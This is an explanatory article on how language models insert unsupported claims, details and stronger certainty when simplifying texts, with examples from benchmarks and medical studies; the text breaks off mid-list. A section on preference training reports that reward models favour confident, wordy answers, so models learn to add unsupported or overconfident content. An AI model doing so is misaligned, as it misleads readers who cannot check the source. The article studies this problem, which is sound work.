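# How language models add claims, details and promises when they simplify text

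## How to tell an explanation from an unsupported addition

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that more people can understand it, without changing its meaning. Editors have long done this by hand for children, language learners and people with aphasia or dyslexia. Language models now do it in seconds for anyone who pastes in a research abstract or an official letter. The result usually reads well, but it sometimes contains statements that the source text does not support.

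*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such rewrite. In SimpleText, research teams run their simplification systems on the same scientific texts; CLEF is the evaluation forum that hosts it. The source text is an abstract that proposes using a neural network to work out the missing pixels when a digital image is enlarged, because enlargement tends to exaggerate jagged edges. One team's system replaced "largest" with "biggest" and split two long sentences, which is ordinary simplification. It also added four sentences. According to one, the method combines high-speed imaging with high-resolution video, and according to another, the results were inconclusive. The last describes the methods as "designed to help people with mental health problems", although nothing in the abstract concerns health.

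Other submissions made similar additions. In the 2024 round, 17 of 36 submissions had whole spurious sentences in at least a tenth of their output, measured against the input sentences, and seven had them in at least half. Some of the spurious text that the organisers collected is leftover prompt wording rather than invention, and the systems are two years old. A current model is unlikely to put mental health into a paper on pixels, but the additions that remain are more plausible and so harder to notice.

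Most people who rely on such rewrites cannot check them. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three models rewrite abstracts of medical trials from an instruction without worked examples, because lay readers would probably use a model that way. Translators are another group. *Using ChatGPT as a CAT tool in Easy Language translation* (2023) describes a trial of the chatbot as an aid for producing Easy Language, a greatly simplified form of a language for people who struggle with ordinary text. One test sentence was about the monthly minimum for parents who had no job before the baby was born.

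Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* that a readable but inaccurate version may in many cases be worse than no access at all. This is their judgement, which they did not test on readers, but there is a plausible reason for it. People who cannot follow a trial report know that they haven't understood it, and ask a doctor or give up, whereas a clear but inaccurate paragraph gives them no sign that they have been misinformed.

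### Faithful, factual, or neither

Researchers tend to call all invented content "hallucination", but the term covers two separate faults. A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with the source text and factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source text contains. For example, a rewrite that copies a wrong date from its source text is faithful but not factual.

A detail can be true even when the source text doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Several systems summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary placed the election in 2016, named the candidate Zac Goldwin and described him as the Labour candidate. The article never gives the year, but the election was in 2016, and the journalist's own summary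 includes the year. So the date is true but unsupported, the surname is false and unsupported, and the party contradicts the article.

A rewrite is faithful when the source text entails it, meaning that the rewrite must be true whenever the source is true. Maynez and colleagues therefore do not count a paraphrase, or anything else a reader can infer from the document, as a hallucination. An unsupported addition is a statement in the rewrite that the source neither contains nor implies, whether or not it is true. In their sample, over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. That figure comes from one-sentence news summaries written by the small systems of 2020, so it is not a reliable guide to present models, although the distinction between implied and unsupported statements still applies to them.

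Maynez and colleagues think a true addition is acceptable if it improves the summary and agrees with the document and with background knowledge, though they add that their field has reached no consensus. Others accept only what the source text supports. *PRISM* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, includes a prompt for a model judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's output. The prompt describes the judge as a "strict hallucination auditor" and instructs it to find "new or unsupported factual claims" in a simplification. Taken literally, that instruction would require the judge to mark both the year 2016 and a correct definition of a hard word as faults.

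A checker can apply the strict rule using only the two texts, and an organisation that sends out a rewrite can at least vouch for its own source text. But the work of human editors shows the rule's drawbacks.

### Additions that readers need

Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, were the first to use data to study how editors add content when they simplify text. They define elaborative simplification as adding content where the reader needs a difficult concept or a piece of reasoning explained. They used Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for lower reading levels. They looked for sentences in the simple versions that matched nothing in the originals, had crowd workers check the candidates, and kept 1,299. Only some of these were definitions; many were explanations that made sense only within that one article, and a few added further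 facts about an event.

In *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which unspoken question each of the same 1,299 sentences answers. The most common question, "what is that?", accounted for 34%. Another 16% of the sentences give an example, 14% a consequence, 12% a cause and 8% a procedure. The editors also tended to explain words that are rarer than the rest of the article. Wu and colleagues cite older experiments in which elaborations of this sort helped second-language readers understand a text, even though they made it longer.

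Two of their examples show the difference. In an article that mentions a call centre, the editor added that call centre workers help people over the phone. This is true of call centres in general, and anyone can confirm it. In an article about Wallenda, a tightrope walker who crosses between buildings, the editor added that there are no nets to catch him. This answers a question a child would ask, but it is a claim about Wallenda's walks in particular, and making it requires knowing about them. An editor at a news service can find out whether there are nets. A model that has only the article can't, and if it guesses, readers can't tell the guess from a checked fact by reading the text.

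From here on, "explanatory addition" means a definition or piece of background added on purpose to help the reader. Like the mental-health sentence, it goes beyond the source text, but someone wanted it there and someone can vouch for it.

Such material is common in medical writing. A plain language summary is a short account of a study or review for the general public. In *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (2023), annotators compared the English summaries with the technical abstracts sentence by sentence and found no match for 591 of the 1,756 summary sentences. The vast majority of the added information explained a concept or defined a term. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with degrees in biomedical science labeled 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written summaries. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that added new content, and 66% of those could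 not be checked against the abstract.

The finer count in You and Guo gives a reason to check explanations before accepting them. Of the 1,213 explanatory sentences, 82 were definitions and 533 were background, but 512 concerned the methods or results of the research itself. This is probably because the researchers wrote the summaries of their own studies and drew on what they knew. A model that imitates the style of such summaries from the abstract alone lacks that knowledge. The annotators also had trouble deciding whether a sentence simplified the abstract or added to it. Their agreement was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

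Automatic checks also have trouble telling explanations from unsupported additions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested answers to questions rather than simplifications, but the mechanism is the same. A model cut the elaborations from 140 answers that two human annotators had both accepted, and left the remaining words unchanged. The rate at which a faithfulness-style check wrongly flagged these answers fell by more than half. The elaborations had lowered the check's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are real errors. A check that flags everything new will score well on recall, the share of real errors that it flags, but it will also flag many harmless definitions.

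Which additions are wanted also depends on the publisher. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) accounts for this explicitly by giving its model judge the source text, the rewrite and an example that shows which kinds of edit are usual. A children's newspaper and a tax office would supply very different examples.

### Insertion, deletion and substitution

For labelling what has changed between two texts, the scheme of Devaraj and colleagues is the simplest in use. Insertion means that the rewrite contains information that the source text does not mention. Deletion means that information has gone missing. Substitution means that the rewrite alters information so that the meaning changes, as when a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 cats and 200 dogs. Each pair of sentences gets a separate label for each of the three, because they can occur together, and each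 label has a level of severity:

- 0 for no change or a trivial one
- 1 for a change that matters but leaves the main idea intact
- 2 for a change that does not preserve the main idea

A further label, −1, marks gibberish. Devaraj and colleagues use "error" for everything the scheme covers, including changes a publisher might welcome. A good definition would count as an insertion, so a reviewer still has to assess a change after labelling it.

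| Source text | Rewrite | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mutanabbi Street "has always been a hotbed of dissent" | The street is "a place where protest marches are held" | Insertion, level 2 |
| A couple could not afford their son's university classes | The same, but beginning "When he grew up" | Insertion, level 1 |
| Mayfield sang on "message-oriented records", two of them named | He sang on "records that had a message", with no titles | Deletion, level 1 |
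| The village of Glinde received its town charter on its 750th anniversary | The anniversary "was renamed" | Substitution, level 2 |

A model wrote only the Glinde rewrite. The other three come from Newsela and were written by professional editors. The addition in the Mutanabbi Street pair is easy to miss. "Hotbed of dissent" is an idiom, so the editor had to explain or replace it. But the rewrite mentions marches, which are not in the original sentence, and people can also express dissent in bookshops and cafés.

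"When he grew up" may not be an addition at all. Newsela's editors rewrote whole articles, so a detail that looks new in one sentence may have come from the sentence before. Devaraj and colleagues note that information kept in the document can still look like an insertion at sentence level. The reliability of a label from a single pair therefore depends on how much of the source text the annotator saw.

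### The fourteen types of Vendeville and colleagues

The three-way scheme predates chatbots and has no category for some of the things they do, such as answering a question nobody asked or repeating part of their instructions. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) presents a larger scheme that covers these errors. It has 14 types in four groups: fluency (A), alignment with the prompt (B), information (C) and simplification (D). Ten annotators applied it to 2,659 sentences that language models had produced for SimpleText in 2024, and found at least one error in 69% of them. A sentence can have several labels. The last column below, which is not part of the original scheme, shows whether each type adds something new to the text.

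| Type | What it covers | Share of sentences | Something new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Random generation | Strings of stray words or numbers | 5.3% | Text, but no statement |
| A2 Syntax error | Sentences too broken to make sense | 7.2% | No |
| A3 Contradiction | The rewrite contradicts itself | 0.9% | Sometimes |
| A4 Punctuation or grammar error | Slips that do not hinder understanding | 9.1% | No |
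| A5 Redundancy | Needless repetition | 4.2% | No |
| B1 Format misalignment | Missing or broken formatting symbols | 1.8% | No |
| B2 Prompt misalignment | An extra question, answer or source text | 3.6% | Yes |
| C1 Factuality hallucination | Conflict with general knowledge, though not with the source text | 0.9% | Yes |
| C2 Faithfulness hallucination | Conflict with the source text | 13.5% | Sometimes |
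| C3 Topic shift | Material about the task or the prompt instead of the source text | 5.7% | Yes |
| D1.1 Overgeneralisation | A specific term or condition gives way to a broader claim | 11.5% | No new fact, but often a stronger claim |
| D1.2 Overspecification | A broad term gives way to a narrower one | 5.1% | Yes |
| D2.1 Loss of informative content | Important information goes missing | 19.6% | No |
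| D2.2 Out-of-scope generation | Opinions, questions or further information beyond the task | 15.7% | Yes |

The Mutanabbi Street sentence is an example of overspecification. In the paper's example, a study of climate change and wildlife becomes a study of climate change and polar bears. Out-of-scope generation is the broadest type of addition and the most common in this collection. The paper illustrates it with a sentence about autonomous vehicles that shifts to the talking car in a television series.

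The table leaves out definitions and context that the reader needs, because Vendeville and colleagues do not treat them as errors. They call a fact that is new and important a "clarification". This is a sensible change to the strict rule, but their formal account assumes that every important fact is true and on topic. To tell a clarification from an out-of-scope addition, an annotator must therefore already know whether the statement is true. An annotator can check a definition in a dictionary. But an invented, plausible detail about the study contradicts neither the source text nor general knowledge, so an annotator without access to the study may well mistake it for a clarification.

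The name of C2 can also mislead. In this scheme, a faithfulness hallucination has to contradict the source text, but Maynez and colleagues also count text as unfaithful when the source doesn't support it. Anyone comparing rates from two studies should check which meaning each study uses.

Agreement among annotators was poor. Five of them labelled the same 104 items, and on the same scale, where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.02 for the information group and 0.26 for the simplification group. The shares in the table are therefore rough, and the scheme works better as a list of things to look for than as a measuring tool.

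### Four questions for a new statement

Neither scheme tells a reviewer what to do with the sentence in front of them. For that it helps to put four questions to every statement that looks new:

1. Does the source text entail it?
2. If not, is it a definition or general background, or is it a claim about the case at hand?
3. Where did it come from: general knowledge, other material that the model had in front of it, or nowhere?
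4. What would a reader do because of it?

The first step is claim splitting, which means breaking the text into short statements that a reviewer can check one at a time, since a sentence often holds several. Joseph and colleagues quote a GPT-4 rewrite of a trial of botulinum toxin for chronic whiplash. It contains four statements: scientists ran a study, the medicine was botulinum toxin, the patients had long-lasting neck pain from whiplash, and whiplash is an injury that happens if your head jerks hard. Only the last statement is new, and the medical students who assessed the rewrites accepted it.

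A statement passes the entailment test if it must be true whenever everything in the source text is true. The test has to use the whole source text, as "When he grew up" shows. It also has to include sentences with no new name, number or event, because a claim can become stronger without any of these. This usually happens when the simplified text drops a hedge, a word or phrase that limits a claim, such as "may", "in some patients" or "we are investigating".

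In another pair from Joseph and colleagues, the source text reports that a study "aimed to determine if" the drug raloxifene prevents the effects of diabetes on the bones of rats prone to the disease. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". The drug, the disease and the bones all appear in the source text, but the stated aim does not entail this claim, because the study would have had the same aim even if the drug had done nothing.

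The published schemes classify such cases differently. Joseph and colleagues listed the raloxifene sentence as added information, under "jumping to conclusions". When a model changed studies with "methodological limitations" into studies "of poor quality", Devaraj and colleagues labelled the change a level 2 insertion. Vendeville and colleagues would class such cases as overgeneralisation, as when a vaccine shown to prevent measles in children becomes a vaccine that "prevents diseases". A reviewer can find these cases without choosing a category, by marking every hedge in the source text and checking that each one is still in the rewrite.

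If the source text does not entail the statement, a reviewer should next determine what kind of statement it is. A definition or piece of general background does not depend on the case, so the reviewer can check it in a reference work. This check matters because a false statement can read like a helpful definition. Vendeville and colleagues illustrate factuality hallucination with a rewrite that explains autonomous vehicles as "vehicles that can fly". A claim about the specific case, like the missing nets under Wallenda, needs evidence about that case. Without that evidence, the reviewer should remove the claim, however natural it sounds.

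The origin of an addition determines where a reviewer can check it. The year 2016 came from general knowledge, and an almanac confirms it. The name Goldwin matches no Conservative MP, so looking further would be wasted effort. Additions can also come from other material in the prompt, a source that people forget. In one of the topic-shift examples in Vendeville and colleagues, the prompt contained a worked example about drones that learn to fly through city streets by imitating a pilot, followed by the source text about autonomous vehicles, and the model's "simplification" was about the drones. This causes only confusion when the example is a published abstract, but if the prompt holds a case file or staff notes, the same mistake can disclose an internal detail, which is information the organisation holds but did not mean to send to this reader. Such a detail may be true, in which case the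 file will confirm it and a reviewer who checks only for truth will let it through.

How much evidence a statement needs depends on what the reader is likely to do after reading it, and this can overrule the answers to the other three questions. Joseph and colleagues describe a trial that compared injections of morphine and of a steroid into arthritic knees. The abstract concludes that morphine is "possibly a better option". GPT-4 reported this fairly, then added that if granny or grandpa has pain from osteoarthritis, a morphine injection could help them better. The assessor commented that this is not good advice, "even though the information within is technically true". Little in the added sentence is new except the person it addresses, but that turns a finding about a group of patients into a suggestion for a family. The same question applies to statements that commit the sender to something,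 such as a refund, a deadline or a guarantee. A loose definition of whiplash would do the reader little harm, but a loose sentence about an injection or a refund date can send someone to a clinic or make them stop chasing their money, so a reviewer who is short of time should check sentences of that kind first.

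## Why models add material when they simplify

A language model simplifies a text by writing a new one, a word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it chooses something that is likely to come next. The source text in the prompt strongly affects what is likely. The model's training also affects it, so the model can add material that isn't in the source, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which words came from where. There are at least five overlapping explanations for why these additions are common, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

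### Additions in the training examples

Researchers used to train simplification models on pairs of sentences, one difficult and one that a person had made simpler. The model learned to produce the simpler sentence from the difficult one. If the simpler sentence contained material that the difficult one lacked, the model could learn to add material too.

Devaraj and colleagues counted how often the simple version adds material in two widely used collections of paired text. Wikilarge has 296,000 roughly matched pairs from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and Newsela has 96,000 from news articles. In a sample of Newsela pairs at the simplest reading level, 20.2% of the simple sentences had a minor insertion (level 1 in their scheme) and 11.1% had a major one (level 2). In Wikilarge, the figures were 6.3% and 0.3%.

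Nearly a third of the sentences by professional editors contained something new, although some of it, like "When he grew up", may have come from a neighbouring sentence. For example, an article may say in one sentence that a storm hit Galveston on Tuesday, and in the next that the sea wall gave way. An editor who wants short sentences that make sense alone may write "The sea wall in Galveston broke on Tuesday." If the software that pairs original and simplified sentences matches this only with the second original sentence, the place and day look like additions. A model trained on such pairs isn't given the sentence that contained those details, so it can imitate the editor only by producing a plausible place and day.

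Devaraj and colleagues also labelled the output of five models on sentences from the same collections:

| Writer | Sentences from | Minor insertion | Major insertion | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | Newsela | 20.2% | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| Human editors | Wikilarge | 6.3% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| T5 | Newsela | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| T5 | Wikilarge | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| EditNTS | Newsela | 0.7% | 2.7% | 27.2% |
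| EditNTS | Wikilarge | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Dress | Newsela | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Dress | Wikilarge | 0.8% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Access | Wikilarge | 8.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| ControlTS | Wikilarge | 7.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

T5, a general language model that Devaraj and colleagues trained further on each collection, fits the explanation well. It inserted material in about one sentence in six on Newsela and about one in forty on Wikilarge. The other models fit less well. Dress inserted nothing on Newsela, and EditNTS inserted less there than on Wikilarge, although more than a quarter of its Newsela output was gibberish. Access and ControlTS added material slightly more often than Wikipedia's editors had. Devaraj and colleagues concluded that insertions in the output have no clear relationship to insertions in the data.

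These models are now outdated. The T5 version in the test had about 220 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and it learned simplification from one collection at a time. Current chatbots learn from an enormous range of text and then from instructions and feedback. That text presumably includes many human simplifications that add material, but we can't tell from the 2022 figures how much those additions affect current chatbots.

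### A simpler word can force a choice

The marches in the Mutanabbi Street sentence might also have come from a neighbouring sentence, but a simpler explanation is that few everyday words are as broad as "dissent". A careful writer could say that people there have always disagreed openly with those in power. Most people find marches easier to picture, but mentioning them makes the claim more specific. Devaraj and colleagues list changes of specificity among the recurring patterns in Newsela's insertions.

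A model can make such a choice even when it has the entire source text. The closest experimental evidence comes from word definitions. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words that have several meanings, such as "bat". They asked in three ways: plainly, "in simple language", and "like I am 5 years old". An answer counted as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user meant.

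When the question was asked plainly, 69% to 84% of answers were complete, depending on the model. Asking for simple language lowered this to between 22% and 44%, and asking for an explanation for a five-year-old lowered it to between 1% and 16%. Most answers for a five-year-old gave one meaning and did not hint at any other. The models had listed several meanings when asked plainly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the drop. A reminder that some words have more than one meaning raised the share of complete answers from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 51 percentage points in the five-year-old condition.

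The evidence is indirect, because context usually settles what a word in a source text means. But when models left out some of a word's meanings, they were most likely to keep the common ones. A rewrite is therefore most likely to go wrong where the source text uses an everyday word in an unusual or deliberately broad sense, as legal and medical texts often do.

### Conflict with what the model has learned

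The summary that dated Zac Goldsmith's election to 2016 gave a year that wasn't in the article. The model may have learned that year in training. A bolder hypothesis is that a model can also follow its training when the source text contradicts it.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tests the question in its title. The researchers took local facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia and stored each as a subject, a relation and an object. From these they made a counterfactual set, by swapping names, places and dates for others of the same type, and a fictional set with invented names. Nine models then had to turn the data into natural sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language with about 25,000 speakers. Like simplification, this task requires the model to express everything in the input and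 nothing else. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each result from 1 to 5.

The researchers expected a clear conflict and found a very weak one. On average, sentences from counterfactual data scored 0.049 points lower than sentences from true data, and those from fictional data scored 0.030 points lower. For the largest models, the averages were 4.92 for counterfactual data and 4.94 for true data. The judge may account for part of this small gap, because its scores were slightly higher than those of human annotators, especially for true inputs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the counterfactual penalty would have been 0.177 points, but that model's scores matched the annotators' much less closely.

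The pattern of errors gives the idea a little more support. Kochelka and colleagues also had each model classify the inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual. Small models added unsupported information to 3.6% of the inputs they classified as factual, 7.2% of the counterfactual ones and 12.8% of the fictional ones. The rate rose from 1.3% to a little over 2% in medium-sized models and stayed between 0.6% and 0.7% in large ones. The figures for small models are hard to interpret because their classifications were hardly better than chance.

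Models sometimes clearly use their own knowledge instead of the input. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. In both cases, the model was instructed to use only the supplied data. A stricter prompt, which described the data as authoritative and forbade corrections, made almost no difference to the average scores.

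In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewriting changes how certain a claim sounds, and also asked each model whether it supported or opposed the claim. They found no meaningful correlation between a model's stance and the change in certainty, as there would be if models strengthened the claims they supported and weakened the others.

Conflict between the source text and the model's training is thus a minor cause at most, especially in large models. But both experiments concern claims that the source text makes. A typical addition, like the year 2016, appears where the source text makes no claim, so no conflict can arise. The weak results don't rule out that models fill such gaps with general knowledge.

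### What texts of this kind usually contain

A report of a study normally ends with a result, and an apology for a delay normally includes what someone is doing to fix it. Because a model generates text that is likely to come next, it may add these parts when the source lacks them. This would explain why one rewrite in the last section reported inconclusive results for a paper that only proposed a method.

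Another example is a medical model that Devaraj and colleagues examined, which had learned from systematic medical reviews in the Cochrane Library and their plain language summaries. The source text reported no difference in operating time or complication rates. The model wrote that there was "not enough evidence" to determine whether there was an important difference, and added a comparison with conventional surgery. This replaced a finding with a claim that the evidence was insufficient. Such reviews very often report insufficient evidence, so the model may simply have reproduced the usual wording. Human editors do something similar in Newsela, where they repeatedly add "experts said" to the start of sentences whose originals mention no expert.

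Examples like these are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The best figures come from Belem and colleagues, who had five models rewrite 397 research findings both as a paraphrase and as a sentence for *The New York Times*. A model judge then compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of its source. On a sample of pairs, the model's judgments were closer to the average judgment of 129 people than those of a typical person in the group.

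Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of the original in 48% of paraphrases and 75% of news sentences, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 60% and 75%. Both models adopted phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Researchers have" followed by a strong verb like "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original wording ("We find"), and its rate rose only from 38% to 44%. Larger Claude and Gemini models did somewhat better on the news task, but Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty in 56% of cases.

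By comparison, when the same models paraphrased or simplified single sentences from chest X-ray reports, they changed the certainty in 13% to 38% of cases. Radiologists have firm conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and a model may have learned those just as it learned journalists' habits. Belem and colleagues also offer a different explanation: a model's training data include many general scientific claims but nothing about a particular patient's chest.

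Genre cannot be the only cause, though. Paraphrasing a scientific finding involves no change of genre, yet the models changed the certainty in 38% to 64% of those cases. The judge detected a change in only 24% of the news sentences that human writers had produced from the same findings. If the models had just copied the average habits of journalists, they would have changed the certainty less often.

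These experiments also measure only certainty and don't count invented results, causes or reassurances. When Belem and colleagues had models explain whole X-ray reports to patients, their prompt forbade reassurance, so that test can't show how often models would reassure patients unprompted. Genre remains a plausible explanation for such additions, but the evidence is mainly examples.

### Training on human preferences

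After a chatbot's initial training on text, developers usually train it further using people's judgments of answers. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In a common version of this method, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If people tend to pick answers that look complete and confident, the chatbot will learn to produce them, and an answer that adds nothing to the source text may look incomplete.

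The evidence about the raters is fairly good. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people mark specific errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while false statements and departures from the source lowered it far less.

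In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the raters' error counts with their own careful counts. The raters missed more errors of fact and faithfulness in the assertive texts. More assertive texts also got better overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although this could partly be because good answers seem more assertive. It is less clear whether the training then makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary, and it rests largely on one model, Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than others of similar quality.

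A preference for longer answers may be a second cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among those people choose, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. According to the survey in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), models used as judges share several such biases with people.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Reward models and model judges chose the wordier answer in about 60% of cases. They also often chose the vaguer one. In one pair about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. On pairs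 like this, the reward models' choice differed from that of the majority of human raters more than half the time.

This complicates the idea that training simply rewards confidence. A vague answer of this sort makes many claims, none of them easy to refute. A simplification that ended with a few general benefits of the treatment would fit that preference, but Bharadwaj and colleagues tested answers to questions, not rewrites.

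Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) argue in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* that human preference data often overlook factual accuracy, even when the instructions ask raters to consider it. They used automatic scores instead of human choices. A model wrote two nearly identical summaries of each document, and two programs scored how well each summary agreed with the document. The researchers discarded pairs on which the programs disagreed and trained models on the rest. Models of several types and sizes then wrote summaries that were more consistent with their sources. Preference training can therefore make summaries more faithful, but the effect depends heavily on what it rewards.

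Preference training is a well-supported explanation for additions in simplified texts, but it is still a conjecture. Belem and colleagues consider it a possible cause of the rise in certainty. They cite an earlier comparison in which models began to prefer confident phrases only after training on human feedback. But that comparison used question answering, and they say it doesn't settle the matter for rewriting.

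### How additions accumulate

A low rate of additions per sentence can mean a high rate per document. Suppose that each sentence of a rewrite has a 1% chance of containing an unsupported addition, independently of the other sentences. The chance that a 40-sentence text contains no additions is then 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about a third of such texts would contain at least one. If the chance per sentence were 0.1%, about 4% of texts would contain an addition, and if it were 5%, about 87% would.

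Assuming that additions occur independently is convenient but probably wrong. At a rate of 1%, a hundred such texts contain 40 additions on average, however these are distributed. If the additions cluster, with four in each affected text, only ten texts have any. A reviewer who finds one addition therefore has reason to read the rest of that text more closely.

Many texts also go through more than one rewrite. A hospital might have a model simplify a leaflet, then shorten it for a website, then translate it. With the same 1% rate and 40 sentences each time, the chance of at least one addition rises to 55% after two rounds and 70% after three. Each round also takes the previous output as its source, so even a faithful rewrite will preserve a detail invented in an earlier round.

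Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, followed this process over 100 rounds. They took 150 short passages from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts) and had a model translate each one from English into another language and back in each round. Another model then split the result into short statements and checked them against the original. In one example, the original passage is about a lorry driver who has to pay a fine because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus has received the fine. By the fiftieth, the bus is receiving compensation and the passage includes an explosion.

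Accuracy fell roughly 2.5 to 5.5 times as fast when texts were translated through Thai as when they were translated through French, depending on the model and the collection. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, only about 5% of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and translation adds difficulties of its own. But Mohamed and colleagues also told the models to rephrase 30 news texts in English while preserving the full meaning. Accuracy declined more steadily in this test and was still declining after 100 rounds.

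They found that the losses depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A low temperature isn't always safe, though, since Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness made changes of certainty more frequent.

Belem and colleagues ran shorter chains, of five paraphrases, with more recent models. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. For X-ray reports, the change kept growing over later rounds, almost entirely toward more certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. The X-ray sentences contain about three times as many expressions of doubt per hundred words as the scientific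 ones, so there was more doubt to remove in each round.

A text can lose detail in this way but keep its general message. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, and other models used the rephrased notes to predict whether the patient would return to hospital and to assign diagnosis codes. The predictions remained about as good as before, but the coding, which depends on fine detail, got steadily worse.

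In the largest test of repeated editing, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models ordinary office tasks using real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and program code. Every task came with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers could measure damage without anyone reading the documents. Each document went through ten pairs of tasks, or 20 edits.

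At the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was 50%. Models did more damage to long documents than to short ones, and more when the documents came with related but irrelevant files. Without these files, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 out of 100. Newer models have since appeared and probably do better, as progress had been fast. GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7.

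About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least ten points in a single round (one pair of tasks). Other rounds left the document almost intact. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed this way in 38% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 55%. This uneven pattern is a reason to distrust the assumption of independence in the calculation above, although Laban and colleagues measured damage per round, not additions per sentence.

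Their scores do not count additions separately either. They divide the damage into deleted and corrupted content, and an invented entry would fall under corruption, along with a wrong number or a misplaced line. Most of the damage was deletion in weaker models and corruption in the best ones. Corruption is harder to catch when checking a rewrite, because a reader may notice the gap left by a missing paragraph, but a wrong entry looks like all the others. Comparing the latest version with the one before it will not reveal an error that both contain, so the checker has to compare it with the original source text.

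## Medical reports and research summaries

Researchers have compared simplified texts with their sources more often in medicine than in any other field. A 2026 systematic review, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, covers 38 studies on radiology alone, in which 508 people assessed 12,922 simplified reports written by models. But its main outcomes are ratings by laypeople and clinicians, and scores from readability formulas, which are based on features such as word and sentence length. Few medical studies count unsupported additions separately from other errors. In the others, the best guide to whether the reported errors include additions is what the assessors were looking for.

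The models in these studies are also old. Of the 38 radiology studies, 35 used OpenAI's GPT models, and results often appear a year or more after the models did the rewriting. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, November 2026) compared a model with human experts, but the model was Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in early 2025. The error rates below therefore come from models that their developers have since replaced.

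### Discharge summaries

*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to count additions separately, although the model it used, GPT-4, is now mainly of historical interest. A discharge summary is a doctor's account of a hospital stay, written when the patient leaves and full of technical terms and abbreviations. In the summer of 2023, the team used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 of them as one-page sets of questions and answers, after spending six weeks refining the prompt through hundreds of versions. Twenty-five resident physicians (doctors in training) then compared the rewrites with the originals, with two reading each one.

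Of the 100 reviews, 54 gave the top mark for accuracy. In the other 46, Zaretsky and colleagues counted 24 omissions, 4 hallucinations and 18 inaccuracies of other kinds. The four comments about hallucinations were these:

- According to the rewrite, the patient's dizziness had got better. The original mentioned no improvement.
- The rewrite mentioned an infection, but nothing in the original indicated one.
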